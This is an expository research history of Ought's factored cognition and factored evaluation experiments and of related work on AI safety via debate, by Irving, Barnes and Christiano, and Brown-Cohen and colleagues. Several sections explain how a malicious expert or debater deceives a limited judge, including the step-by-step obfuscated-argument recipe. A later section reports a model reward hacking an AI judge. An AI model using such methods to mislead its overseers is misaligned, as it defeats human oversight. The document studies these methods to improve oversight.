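The Relay players were a less select group than the Mosaic participants, and Ought reported that their skill at Project Euler problems varied widely. Some could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time. A chain may therefore have failed because of the ten-minute turns or because its members did not know the mathematics. Successes are also hard to interpret, because one strong player who recognised the type of puzzle could have done most of the work in a single turn.

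The players were also mostly strangers. A player who didn't know who had written the code had little basis for trusting it, and Ought confirmed that players sometimes introduced bugs. Checking all the code could take the whole turn, but an error could remain for 41 turns if nobody checked. Colleagues who know each other's habits can better guess where to look for bugs.

Finally, few people played Relay often enough to get good at it. Players have to resist trying to get as far as they can on the problem, and instead make a small contribution that helps the next person. Ought found that people usually needed several turns to get a feel for this. Players averaged fewer than three turns each, and because the regulars took many of the turns, most of the others must have had even less practice. Goldhaber and Evans thought players might do better as they gained experience and developed strategies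 for dividing the work.

Ought began running Relay with small teams to deal with these problems, but later set the project aside. Goldhaber said the relays had given him a much better sense of how to design software and strategies for divided work. He could not tell whether the puzzles had been so hard for the groups because of the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software, and he did not think there was much to conclude about factored cognition itself.

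## Judges who could read only 650 characters

In both Mosaic and Relay, groups had to produce answers. In the factored evaluation experiments that Ought began in March 2019, people who had read a whole text supplied competing answers, and participants who had not read it split up the work of deciding which was better.

### The case for judging

Generation needed what Ought called "extremely large trees of work". Oracles could replace whole branches, but somebody still had to choose which ones to leave for the restricted participants, and a friendly organiser might choose branches they could manage. An opponent who wins by finding a branch where splitting fails will look for the hardest one. With such an opponent, experts supply most of the answers and the group mainly checks the ones the opponent contests, which is already close to evaluation.

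Ought argued against rebuilding answers that experts can already give, thinking especially of machine learning systems that go straight from a question to an answer. If people can judge the answers, it doesn't matter that nobody can follow how the system reached them. The argument is weaker for a group of people with no expert to consult, since they still have to produce the answer themselves.

The noun-listing task shows why a model needs a judge as well as a demonstration. Suppose a person lists the nouns in "The dog chased the cat across the garden" as "dog, cat, garden", and a model learns from this example. One version then answers "dog, cat" and another answers "dog, cat, garden, chased". The example alone doesn't show which answer is better, because one leaves out a noun and the other adds a verb. A judge can compare the two lists and choose the better one, and the developers can train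 the model on her choice.

How much easier it is to judge work than to produce it depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) divides tasks into three levels of difficulty for a human supervisor. At the first level, she can do the task herself. At the second, she can't do it but can recognize a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip. At the third, a flaw in the result may be too subtle for her to notice unless someone points it out. Ought's judges had tasks of this third kind, so switching from producing to judging made the work easier only if the experts pointed out the right flaws.

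### How the game worked

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains the idea with the example of deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because of the risk of complications, and another recommends it because it will save money over ten years. Someone without medical knowledge can't tell which advice is better, but she can read the most recent clinical trial and check which of two experts has correctly listed the factors it mentions. Ought hoped to connect the hard question to checkable ones through a series of questions of intermediate difficulty.

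A typical game in the experiments went as follows:

1. Two experts read a whole album review from Pitchfork, an online music magazine. A judge who has not seen the review has to decide what its author thinks of the album.
2. Each expert gives the judge an answer. One expert is honest and the other is malicious, and the judge doesn't know which is which.
3. The judge can ask the experts up to six follow-up questions. She may read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words.
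4. Each follow-up question starts a new game. The experts give two competing answers to it, and a different judge decides between them under the same rules.
5. Once she has the answers she needs, the original judge picks one of the two original answers.

If the 650-character limit covers everything a judge sees, follow-up answers have to be very short. For example, if the question and the two answers take up 200 characters, six follow-up answers can average only 75 characters each, or about a dozen words.

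Stuhlmüller described the experts' instructions in a June 2019 talk. Ought told the honest expert to be as accurate and helpful as possible. It told the malicious expert to trick the judge with a plausible answer that anyone who had read the whole text would clearly see was wrong. At that time only the malicious expert earned a reward for winning, and Ought relied on the honest one to do the right thing. In the long run Stuhlmüller wanted to reward both.

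The experts could lie in their answers, but not about what the review said or where in it a quotation came from. A game of this kind needs some facts that the players can't lie about. Irving and colleagues give the example of two people arguing over whether a coin landed heads or tails. If nobody ever reveals the coin, the judge learns nothing from the argument. Even a genuine quotation can mislead a judge who can't see the sentences around it.

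In the same talk, Stuhlmüller demonstrated a game about a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge had to decide whether the plan could have worked. According to one answer, it had fundamental problems, and according to the other, it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it.

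The judge asked for the best argument for the second answer and was told that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat out of pykrete. She then asked how strong this argument was, and got two more competing answers, that it was strong and that certain facts refuted it. Further down the tree, another judge only had to decide whether the programme's makers had doubted that pykrete would work at full scale. One expert quoted a passage about pykrete being bulletproof. The other quoted one saying that the makers had built a small boat but doubted that an aircraft carrier was possible. The second quotation clearly answers the question, and a judge can see this without having heard of Project Habakkuk.

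This was an example for an audience, so it shows how a game should go rather than how games usually went. It depends on someone asking the question that leads to the decisive quotation. If the first judge had asked about the commanders' motives instead, she might have used up her six questions without reaching the problem of scale.

### How the games multiply

A judge who uses all six follow-up questions starts six new games. If each of the new judges also asks six questions, there are 36 games at the next level and 216 at the one after that. With $d$ levels of follow-up questions, the whole tree contains

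$$1 + 6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^d = \frac{6^{d+1} - 1}{5}$$

games, including the original one.

| Levels of follow-up questions | Games if every judge asks six questions | Games if only one question per judge starts a new game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 43 | 3 |
| 3 | 259 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,555 | 5 |

Each judge could ask at most six sub-questions, and a game ended early if the judge felt able to choose an answer without asking any. But Ought found that trees became too large here as well. In an extreme case, a tree ran for over two months without anybody choosing an answer to the main question. Its judges had asked 42 sub-questions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. The rules allow 42 sub-questions within just two levels (6 + 36), though Ought's tree may have been deeper, with fewer questions at each level.

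The tree had about four and a half assignments per question, counting the main question. Two experts and a judge would account for three of these. Some of the others may have been judges returning to their own questions after waiting for answers to ones they had asked. The 195 assignments were spread over two months, or about three a day, so the tree was probably idle for far longer than people spent working on it.

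The judgments may also not have been isolated from one another. At least two of the 22 participants must have been experts who had read the text, which leaves at most 20 people to judge 43 questions. If every question had a judge, the judges averaged more than two questions each and could have used what they learned from one to decide another.

Unfinished trees were a serious problem because Ought could not tell whether a strategy led to the right answer until someone chose an answer at the top.

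### One path through the tree

To get trees to finish, Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on one path to play out and give way to each other on everything else. A judge can still ask six questions, but only one of them starts a new game. With three levels of follow-up questions, this cuts the maximum from 259 games to four.

Irving and colleagues had explained why a judge might need to see only a small part of a tree. The best opening move in the board game Go depends on every way the game could continue, and nobody can examine them all. But a beginner can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score. The result is evidence about who played better, even though the beginner could not have judged the moves.

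They also show how to settle a dispute about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She has to split her total between the numbers up to 512 and those above. If she says 97 and 76, the first figure is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then splits the upper range in the same way, and Bob again picks the half with the mistake. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

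This works because Bob knows which half to challenge. If he knew only that 173 was wrong, and exactly one half contained the mistake each time, he would have to guess which half to challenge, and he would follow the mistake all the way down about once in 1,024 attempts.

Most Interesting Branch similarly requires the honest expert to recognise which of the malicious expert's sub-answers is both false and important, and to contest that one. If she contests a harmless answer instead, she concedes the important false one, and the judge above will rely on it. Choosing correctly is fairly easy with an album review, because she has read the whole text and can quickly look things up. It would be much harder with a technical argument whose mistake she could not find herself.

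The experiment also depends on the malicious expert playing well. If he picks a weak strategy, the judges may reach the right answer by a method that would have failed against a better opponent. A few wins for the honest side would be weak evidence unless Ought knew that its malicious experts were good at deceiving people.

Researchers are still working on how to locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can break an easy problem into parts so difficult that the honest debater can't find the mistake, even if both know there is one. Under the paper's rules, the honest debater can win on average without finding the mistake, by giving suitable probabilities to the parts. However, the method also rejects some correct arguments that are too sensitive to small changes in those probabilities.

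### From volunteers to paid contractors

The 2018 experiments used volunteers. For factored evaluation, Ought advertised for contractors at $25 an hour to act as judges, honest experts and malicious experts. They could work from home at any time of day because the game was turn-based. Ought expected skill with language to matter more than mathematics or engineering. It wanted people to work 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, since they would need practice to play at their best. So many people applied that Ought temporarily withdrew the advertisement.

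According to Ought, by October 2019 more than 60 participants were working a total of more than 150 hours a week. That was about one and a half times the total hours used by the Mosaic and Relay experiments combined in the autumn of 2018. At the advertised rate, 150 hours cost $3,750.

People who were not playing also helped run the games. Mati Roy helped manage the contractor network and the experiments' logistics, and Jungwon Byun ran experiment operations. Zak Miller and Andrew Schreiber worked on the software, including better ways to match participants with tasks. If the 150 hours cover only the participants' time, they leave out much of the coordination work.

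On these figures, the average participant worked about two and a half hours a week, half the advertised minimum. Some probably worked much more and others only occasionally. Ought changed the task and the workforce in the same year, so its results can't show whether paid contractors did better than volunteers would have.

### Strategies that play did not produce

By October 2019 Ought had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for questions about a single review. That would have required judges to pick the honest answer consistently, including when the malicious expert was very strong. Ought published no success rate for these games, so it is unclear how far short of that the judges fell, or how they compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

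Ought originally expected participants to develop good strategies on their own, gradually learning which questions to ask, as long as they knew the rules, wanted to win and found out how they had done. Some interesting tactics appeared, but many exploited the specific rules or the style of Pitchfork reviews. Ought wanted strategies that would also work for open-ended questions with no text to quote from.

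Ought found that good strategies were hard to invent, for its own employees as well as for the participants. It concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on this, rather than many people contributing occasionally, and that a background in probability and logic helped. The slow trees probably made learning harder too, because a judge who waits weeks to learn whether she chose correctly has little chance to try something different next time.

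Erol Can Akbaba's strategy, Claim Validation, splits each expert's answer into separate claims. The experts then provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. For example, if an expert answers that a reviewer likes the singing on an album but thinks the songs repeat the band's earlier work, the judge would examine the claim about the singing separately from the claim about repetition. This helps if the malicious expert has attached a false claim to a true one. It also uses up questions quickly, since two answers with three claims each would take all six questions if each claim needed its own.

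Liam Donovan's Malicious Credences asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, and which parts of the answers are likely to mislead. The experts must also provide the evidence that would most help the judge update her beliefs. A malicious expert can give false probabilities, so the judge can't simply choose the answer with the higher probability. But if one expert warns that a phrase in the other's answer is misleading, the judge knows where to ask for a quotation.

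Ought thought none of the strategies it had seen was sufficient on its own, but it hoped to build on them. William Saunders and Mati Roy had each proposed starting by asking the experts for a complete argument in a standard format. This idea was close to the claim trees Ought used in its next series.

### When one person slips

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or selected the wrong answer by accident. These errors compound when judges depend on each other's answers. If each judge is right 90% of the time when the answers she receives from below are right, and any mistake ruins the result, then all four judges on a path of four games are right only about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$).

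Ought therefore began to explore ensembling, in which several people do the same small task and vote on the answer. This makes each step more work. With four judges per game, a path of four games needs 16 judgements, while a full tree of 259 games needs 1,036, so voting is much more practical on a single path. Voting is better at removing accidental slips than mistakes that most judges share, such as being fooled by a misleading quotation. Ought had at least four people judge each step in its next series and found that they often disagreed widely.

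Ought also stopped relying on participants to discover strategies. Its employees would now devise strategies they expected to work beyond reading comprehension and test them first on single-layer trees. Ten academics joined a board to review its experiments. In June, Stuhlmüller had hoped for relatively conclusive evidence within about a year on whether the scheme could work for limited sets of questions. But Ought turned from open-ended games to short arguments about film reviews, then ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019.

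## Arguments about film reviews judged one step at a time

In its last series of experiments, Ought dropped the back-and-forth of the 650-character games. An expert wrote the whole argument before any judge saw it, and each judge saw only one step. Judges no longer had to think of good follow-up questions, and a tree could not keep growing while they worked on it. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

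For each argument, Ought picked a film review by Roger Ebert at random. An expert read the review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and this opinion served as the correct answer. The expert then built a claim tree arguing for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which were quotations that undermined a step, for instance by showing the context of a line that the first expert had quoted misleadingly.

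In the fullest version, subclaims support the main claim, and quotations support each subclaim. Suppose the subclaims about gender relations are that the heroine runs the family business and that the film mocks the men who object. One judge sees the quotations about the business and estimates how likely it is that she runs it. Another sees the quotations about the men and estimates how likely it is that the film mocks them. A third sees the main claim and both subclaims, and must estimate how likely the main claim is, assuming the subclaims are true. None of the judges sees the full review or the other steps.

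Ought called this version depth 2. It also tested the same main claims with less structure.

| Depth | What one judge saw | Steps in all trees | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The main claim, with no evidence | 49 | 826 |
| 1 | The main claim, 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttals | 49 | 344 |
| 2 | Either a subclaim with the same amount of quotation, or the main claim with up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals | 207 | 1,552 |

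The 2,722 judgments cover 49 claim trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Ought built 51 trees but left out two that had fewer than four judgments on at least one step.

### Turning estimates into a verdict

Judges answered in percentages, and Ought used a rule with two settings to turn their answers into a verdict on each step. The percentile determined which estimate counted when the judges disagreed, and the threshold determined how high that estimate had to be.

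Suppose four judges put the likelihood of a step at 30%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The 50th percentile, or median, is 65%. The 25th percentile is 52.5%, three-quarters of the way from the lowest estimate to the second lowest, and the 1st percentile is about 31%. The step fails if the 50th percentile must reach 75%, but it passes if the 25th must reach 50% or the 1st must reach 29%. Ought reported results for all three combinations of percentile and threshold.

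Ought used a weakest-link rule to judge the main claim, counting it as true only if every step in its tree passed.

### Ten of the 24 true claims

Ought considered it worse to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. For each depth, it therefore looked for settings with a precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%. Among these, it chose the settings with the highest recall (the share of true claims that the judges accepted). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct. The figures for depths 0 and 1 include all 51 trees.

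| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Someone who answered "false" every time would have an accuracy of 0.51, and the judges at depth 2 got nine more of the 49 trees right than that person would.

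Ought chose all of these settings after seeing the data, and the top row shows how much better that can make a result look. The judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike. When they had to choose between true and false, they guessed right for only 20 of the 51 claims. Yet with the best settings their precision was perfect and their accuracy was above 0.51, because two claims to which they had given high estimates happened to be true.

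The result at depth 2 is much stronger. If Ought had fixed the settings beforehand, a split as uneven as ten true claims to one false one would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand experiments. But Ought picked the best of many combinations, which makes a split like this more likely to occur by chance. The judges probably did learn something from the steps, since depths 1 and 2 both beat depth 0 over a range of settings, but it is less clear how much they learned.

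The same judgments look much worse under other settings. The numbers of accepted claims below follow from the precision and recall Ought reported.

| Settings at depth 2 | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile, 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile, 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.55 |

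(For the middle row, Ought's discussion of individual trees lists nine false claims that passed, one more than its precision figure implies. With nine, the accuracy would be 0.57.)

A more lenient threshold would accept too many false claims. Ought also charted the weakest step of every tree, using the 25th percentile. With a threshold of 25%, all but one of the true claims would pass, and so would 16 of the 25 false ones.

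### Why one sceptic worked better than an average

With the 1st percentile, the result depends almost entirely on the lowest estimate. An average tree at depth 2 had about 32 judgments, and a single sceptical judge could veto the claim with an estimate well below 23%.

The veto worked better than a median because the judges were too trusting. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps in arguments for false claims. The experts who wrote the false claims thought them more obviously false than the judges did. Some true claims got high estimates from everyone, but no false claim got low estimates from everyone. An average would therefore have let through more false claims than a veto, which needs only one person to notice the problem.

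Ought found that judges disagreed widely about the same step. It had expected only occasional slips, which ensembling would smooth out. Almost any voting rule recovers the right answer when most people agree and one misreads the question, but when estimates are spread across the whole scale, the answer depends on which rule the organisers pick.

A veto also makes the result depend on the number of judges, because an extra judge can lower the lowest estimate but never raise it. A step judged by eight people is therefore more likely to fail than one judged by four. Ought required at least four judgments per step but did not control how many more each step received, partly to give participants a steady supply of work.

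### The arithmetic of the weakest link

The weakest-link rule puts heavy demands on each step. If each step of a true claim passes with probability $s$, independently of the others, a tree of 4.2 steps (the average at depth 2) passes with probability $s^{4.2}$. Setting this equal to the observed recall gives

$$s = 0.42^{1/4.2} \approx 0.81.$$

So judges could accept about four-fifths of the steps in true claims and still reject more than half of the claims.

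The assumption that steps fail independently is probably a poor one. A single expert wrote each tree, so a vaguely worded main claim or a careless reading of the review could weaken several steps at once. The same recall would require a pass rate per step of 42% if all the steps in a tree passed or failed together, and about 86% if no tree had more than one failing step.

Some of the false claims may also have failed because judges rejected a sound step, not because they caught the bad one. Suppose a false claim's tree has one bad step and about three sound ones. If sound steps pass 81% of the time, about half of such claims would fail even if no judge noticed the bad step. A strict rule therefore keeps precision high partly by rejecting many claims, whether true or false.

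Ought wanted to show that accuracy improves with depth, and expected a depth-5 tree to settle a larger set of claims reliably. If every claim rests on about 3.2 others, as at depth 2, a depth-3 tree has 14 steps and a depth-5 tree has about 150. If judges passed 81% of sound steps, they would accept only one true claim in 20 at depth 3. To keep a recall of 0.42 at depth 5, they would have to pass 99.4% of sound steps. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but they would have to be much easier for judges to reach that rate.

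The experiment provides little evidence that judges were more accurate at depth 2 than at depth 1. At depth 2, they accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim. Ought needed four and a half times as many judgments at depth 2, and some of the judges there had more text to go on, though part of the extra text was standard wording that added no information. Ought said that its results did not show whether the two depths really differed.

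### What a quotation leaves out

Ought also read through the trees that had gone wrong, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Many false claims had passed because of lost context.

Ought described the pattern with probabilities. Let $S$ be the false claim, $q$ a short quotation and $t$ the full text of the review. In many of the trees,

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

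A judge who sees only the quotation is right to think the claim fairly likely, even though the whole review gives good reason to dismiss it.

For example, one expert claimed that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" angry at their parents and said the film was about "slumming brats". Both phrases could describe teenagers, but several details in the review, including that one of the activists had graduated from college, made clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. These details were in different places, and the expert who wrote the rebuttal had only 200 characters. Reviews could be up to 5,000 characters long, so a rebuttal might show only 4% of one. Ought found that a slightly longer quotation, of perhaps 300 characters, would have been enough in some trees, but in others the relevant context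 was spread through the whole review.

In another tree, more text might not have helped. The false claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges overlooked that none of the subclaims connects the excitement to the political statement. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no sentence in the review describes the gap in the first expert's argument.

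True claims could also be hard to support, because a reviewer may spend a paragraph showing that a film is good without saying so. Ought quoted a paragraph about a decent woman named Ruth, who has to deal with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has a stranger in a bar spoil the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to help with such passages. They can help only if an expert can put into words what the sentences achieve together, since a separate subclaim for each of Ruth's misfortunes would not help the judges.

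| Verdict | What contributed | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted (9 trees) | Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 |
| | A single step was too complex | 8 |
| | The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The main claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| | The rebuttals were badly chosen | 2 |
| True claim rejected (12 trees) | The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| | The truth of the main claim was ambiguous | 5 |
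| | The tree did not give clear enough evidence | 3 |
| | The claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
| | The subclaims were too specific | 3 |

Many trees had more than one problem. In eight of the 21, it was unclear whether the main claim was true, so the judge may have been no more wrong than the expert. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and built the trees also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims.

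Ought proposed a remedy for each problem. Several people could check a main claim before anyone built a tree for it. Judges could get more training, and experts could divide complex steps further. The second expert could write a rebuttal as a claim in their own words, with its own quotations and a further rebuttal. This would have allowed an objection to the gap in the banned-film argument. Ought had not tried any of these remedies, and some of them conflict with the weakest-link rule. For example, dividing a complex step adds steps that have to pass.

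### Easier claims than most

The claims were not representative of what one might want to know about a review. Ought employees wrote them knowing what the experiment was for, and Ought had told them to write claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. The claims also had to stay close to the text, because a long inference does not fit in a tree of four or five steps. Ought pointed out that its employees were unlikely to have chosen an especially convenient set by chance, since the results were mixed. But the results still provide little evidence about harder claims.

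As in the 650-character games, the results also depend on how well the experts lied. Ought suggested that future experimenters check whether untrained experts are worse at defending false claims than true ones. It also did not rule out that its second experts were weak at rebutting particular kinds of claims.

Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, so the steps were less isolated than the design intended. Ought tried to assign people to different trees, asked them whether they had learned anything from other steps, and excluded their judgments if they had. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. These precautions should have removed the worst cases, though they relied on participants noticing and reporting what they had learned.

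Ought changed the instructions to judges slightly as feedback came in, but did not think this had affected the results much. Judges disagreed widely, which Ought took as a sign that the task was still unclear to them. It suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

In Ought's trees, the second expert could look up what the review really said. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can happen when neither side knows where an argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano had tested debates about physics problems, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters.

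Barnes and Christiano recruited their first judges online, but these judges were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers began to accept only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They also changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick that worked. One trick was to make several true claims that together suggested something false, much like the banned-film argument. To counter it, they let the honest debater challenge the inference as well as the individual claims.

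Another trick was for debaters to say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. One solution was to ask a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement to explain it. This gave debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes on what they meant.

No rule solved the problem they called obfuscated arguments. They gave a recipe for it in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim $F$. She picks some statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

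1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Together they imply $F$, which is false, so exactly one of them must be false. If $A$ is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because formal logic counts an if-statement as true whenever its condition is false. If $A$ is true, the second assertion is false, because $F$ is false. She then supports each assertion with another pair built in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be that one. Her opponent knows that $F$ is false, but this doesn't help him find the mistake.

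An opponent who challenges assertions at random has to check 922 of them for a 90% chance of finding the false one. As in the dispute over prime numbers, guessing a single path through the argument will almost always lead to a true assertion. To a judge, the argument will look like a long but correct one whose opponent insists that it contains an error but cannot find it.

The method was looser in the physics debates. The dishonest debater chose a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. After doing this many times, she was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support her answer easily. Barnes and Christiano published examples for problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the method worked for every physics question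 they were studying.

This is good evidence that people can build such arguments, but it does not show how often they would succeed. Barnes and Christiano published no win rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

Ought's procedure would avoid part of the problem, because its judges looked at every step and somebody would see the bad one. But at 7.5 judgments per step, the average at depth 2, 1,024 steps would take 7,680 judgments. The judges would also have to be far more reliable than Ought's, who could not agree on what two short quotations meant. In an honest physics argument that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the two debaters' estimates for the final steps differed by at most four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

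Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument of this kind only if it is short enough to check for flaws, or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident because of concepts and intuitions developed over years, yet be unable to write out steps that a layperson could check. This resembles Stuhlmüller's early worry about textbook exercises, where a solver relies on habits she could not easily list.

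They thought that iterated amplification, the training scheme behind Ought's work, had the same weakness. A bad split of a question can include sub-questions the model cannot answer. The wrong answer it produces may look just like the right answer from a good split, unless someone expands the entire tree of sub-questions.

### Winning without finding the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. One player, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error, but she earns it only if she is right about the direction. At the end, a human judge decides whether the last claim is true.

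Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob puts each at 90%. If Alice says that this is too low for the subclaim she picked, she will be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1 each time. The tenth time she will lose 0.9. Her average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0,$$

so hiding the mistake from both of them earns her nothing. If all ten subclaims are true and she knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. (The full rules also compare Bob's estimates from one round to the next, and the possible rewards grow as the debate goes on, so that an honest Alice recovers her earlier losses once Bob's estimates become inconsistent.)

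An honest Alice still needs an argument that tolerates small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. In their example, the claim is that most studies of a drug show it is effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to turn out not to show this before the majority disappeared, so $\rho = 4$ whether there are 30 studies or 300.

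An argument in which every step must hold is much less stable. A mistake in any step can overturn it, so with 300 steps $\rho$ is 300. Ought's weakest-link rule turns every claim tree into such an argument, although the instability matters little with about four steps. Mathematical proofs usually need every step to hold too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check the mathematical parts of an argument, while the debate could be used for claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

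Their guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The first version of the paper, from 2025, also had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether AI models can learn to play this way. They trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play both roles on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou used shallow trees and no deliberately hidden mistakes, so they did not test the problem the method is meant to solve.

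Debate training has produced better results in mathematics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback) compares it with training a single model to score well with an AI judge. The single model's scores kept rising, but its answers became less accurate after improving at first. Training two models to argue against each other reduced this problem.

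### The end of the human experiments

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to building research software, which later relied on language models. The film-review results, which appeared in January 2020, still included plans for further work. Ought wanted to decide more of the design in advance, separate writing claims from building trees, and eventually evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

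In August 2022, Ought gave some reasons for the change of direction while answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Choosing a good task had felt about as hard as choosing the right way to split it up, and the team had wondered whether to use essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the team found it hard to tell whether the method did not work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings "seemed brittle", depended heavily on assumptions about the task, and looked unlikely to hold up in real use.

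Evans (2020) shared the film-review results on the discussion forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. About three years later, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked there whether this was the final update. The experiments did not seem very conclusive to him, and he could not find the further experiments Ought had mentioned. He also asked what had happened and what it implied about whether alignment schemes based on factored cognition could work. By September 2025, nobody had replied to him under the post.

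## Experiments by others that compared divided with undivided work

Ought had no control group of people doing its tasks alone, so it could not tell why the divided work went so slowly. Turns of 90 seconds or ten minutes may be too short. Participants may have lacked context that other people had, the software may have passed on too little of that context, or most participants may have needed more practice. Other researchers have run experiments, mostly with paid online workers and programmers, that separate some of these explanations.

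### Short pieces without a hand-over

When a group splits a task, each person works for a shorter stretch and then hands the work to someone else. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) studied shorter stretches without the hand-over. Each of 110 online workers did one of three kinds of task, both whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions.

In the arithmetic task, workers added up ten prices on a receipt. In the divided version, they saw one price at a time and added it to a running total. Other workers sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each line contained, either all at once or by comparing two lines at a time. The rest typed out 30 seconds of an audiobook, from either one recording or five short clips.

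Overall, people took longer when they worked in pieces but made fewer mistakes. In the researchers' statistical model, a whole receipt took about 55 seconds, and people got the total wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 5% when they worked in pieces. The divided version took 19 seconds longer according to the model but 42 seconds longer according to the paper's text, making the total time somewhere between 1.3 and 1.8 times as long. Transcription took about as long either way, probably because people with the whole recording paused it about five times and so divided it up themselves.

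Cheng and colleagues also interrupted some of the work eight times with simple arithmetic problems. The interruptions slowed people who were adding up a whole receipt, but hardly slowed those adding it up in pieces. Across all three tasks, the evidence for this difference was weak ($p \approx 0.10$).

These multipliers are far lower than those Ought's figures imply for reading questions, so working in short stretches probably doesn't fully explain Ought's results. But Cheng and colleagues chose tasks that divide easily and worked out the division themselves. When people add numbers, a running total contains everything the next step needs, whereas someone halfway through a question about why a narrator left a dinner has nothing as compact to write down.

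### Taking over someone else's work

*Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) studied the hand-over between workers hired on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In some groups, each worker saw what earlier workers had produced, as in Relay. In others, the same number of people each did the whole task alone, and the researchers used votes or the most common answer to get a single result. The comparison shows whether seeing other people's work helps, but it lacks a solo baseline because the undivided work also took several people.

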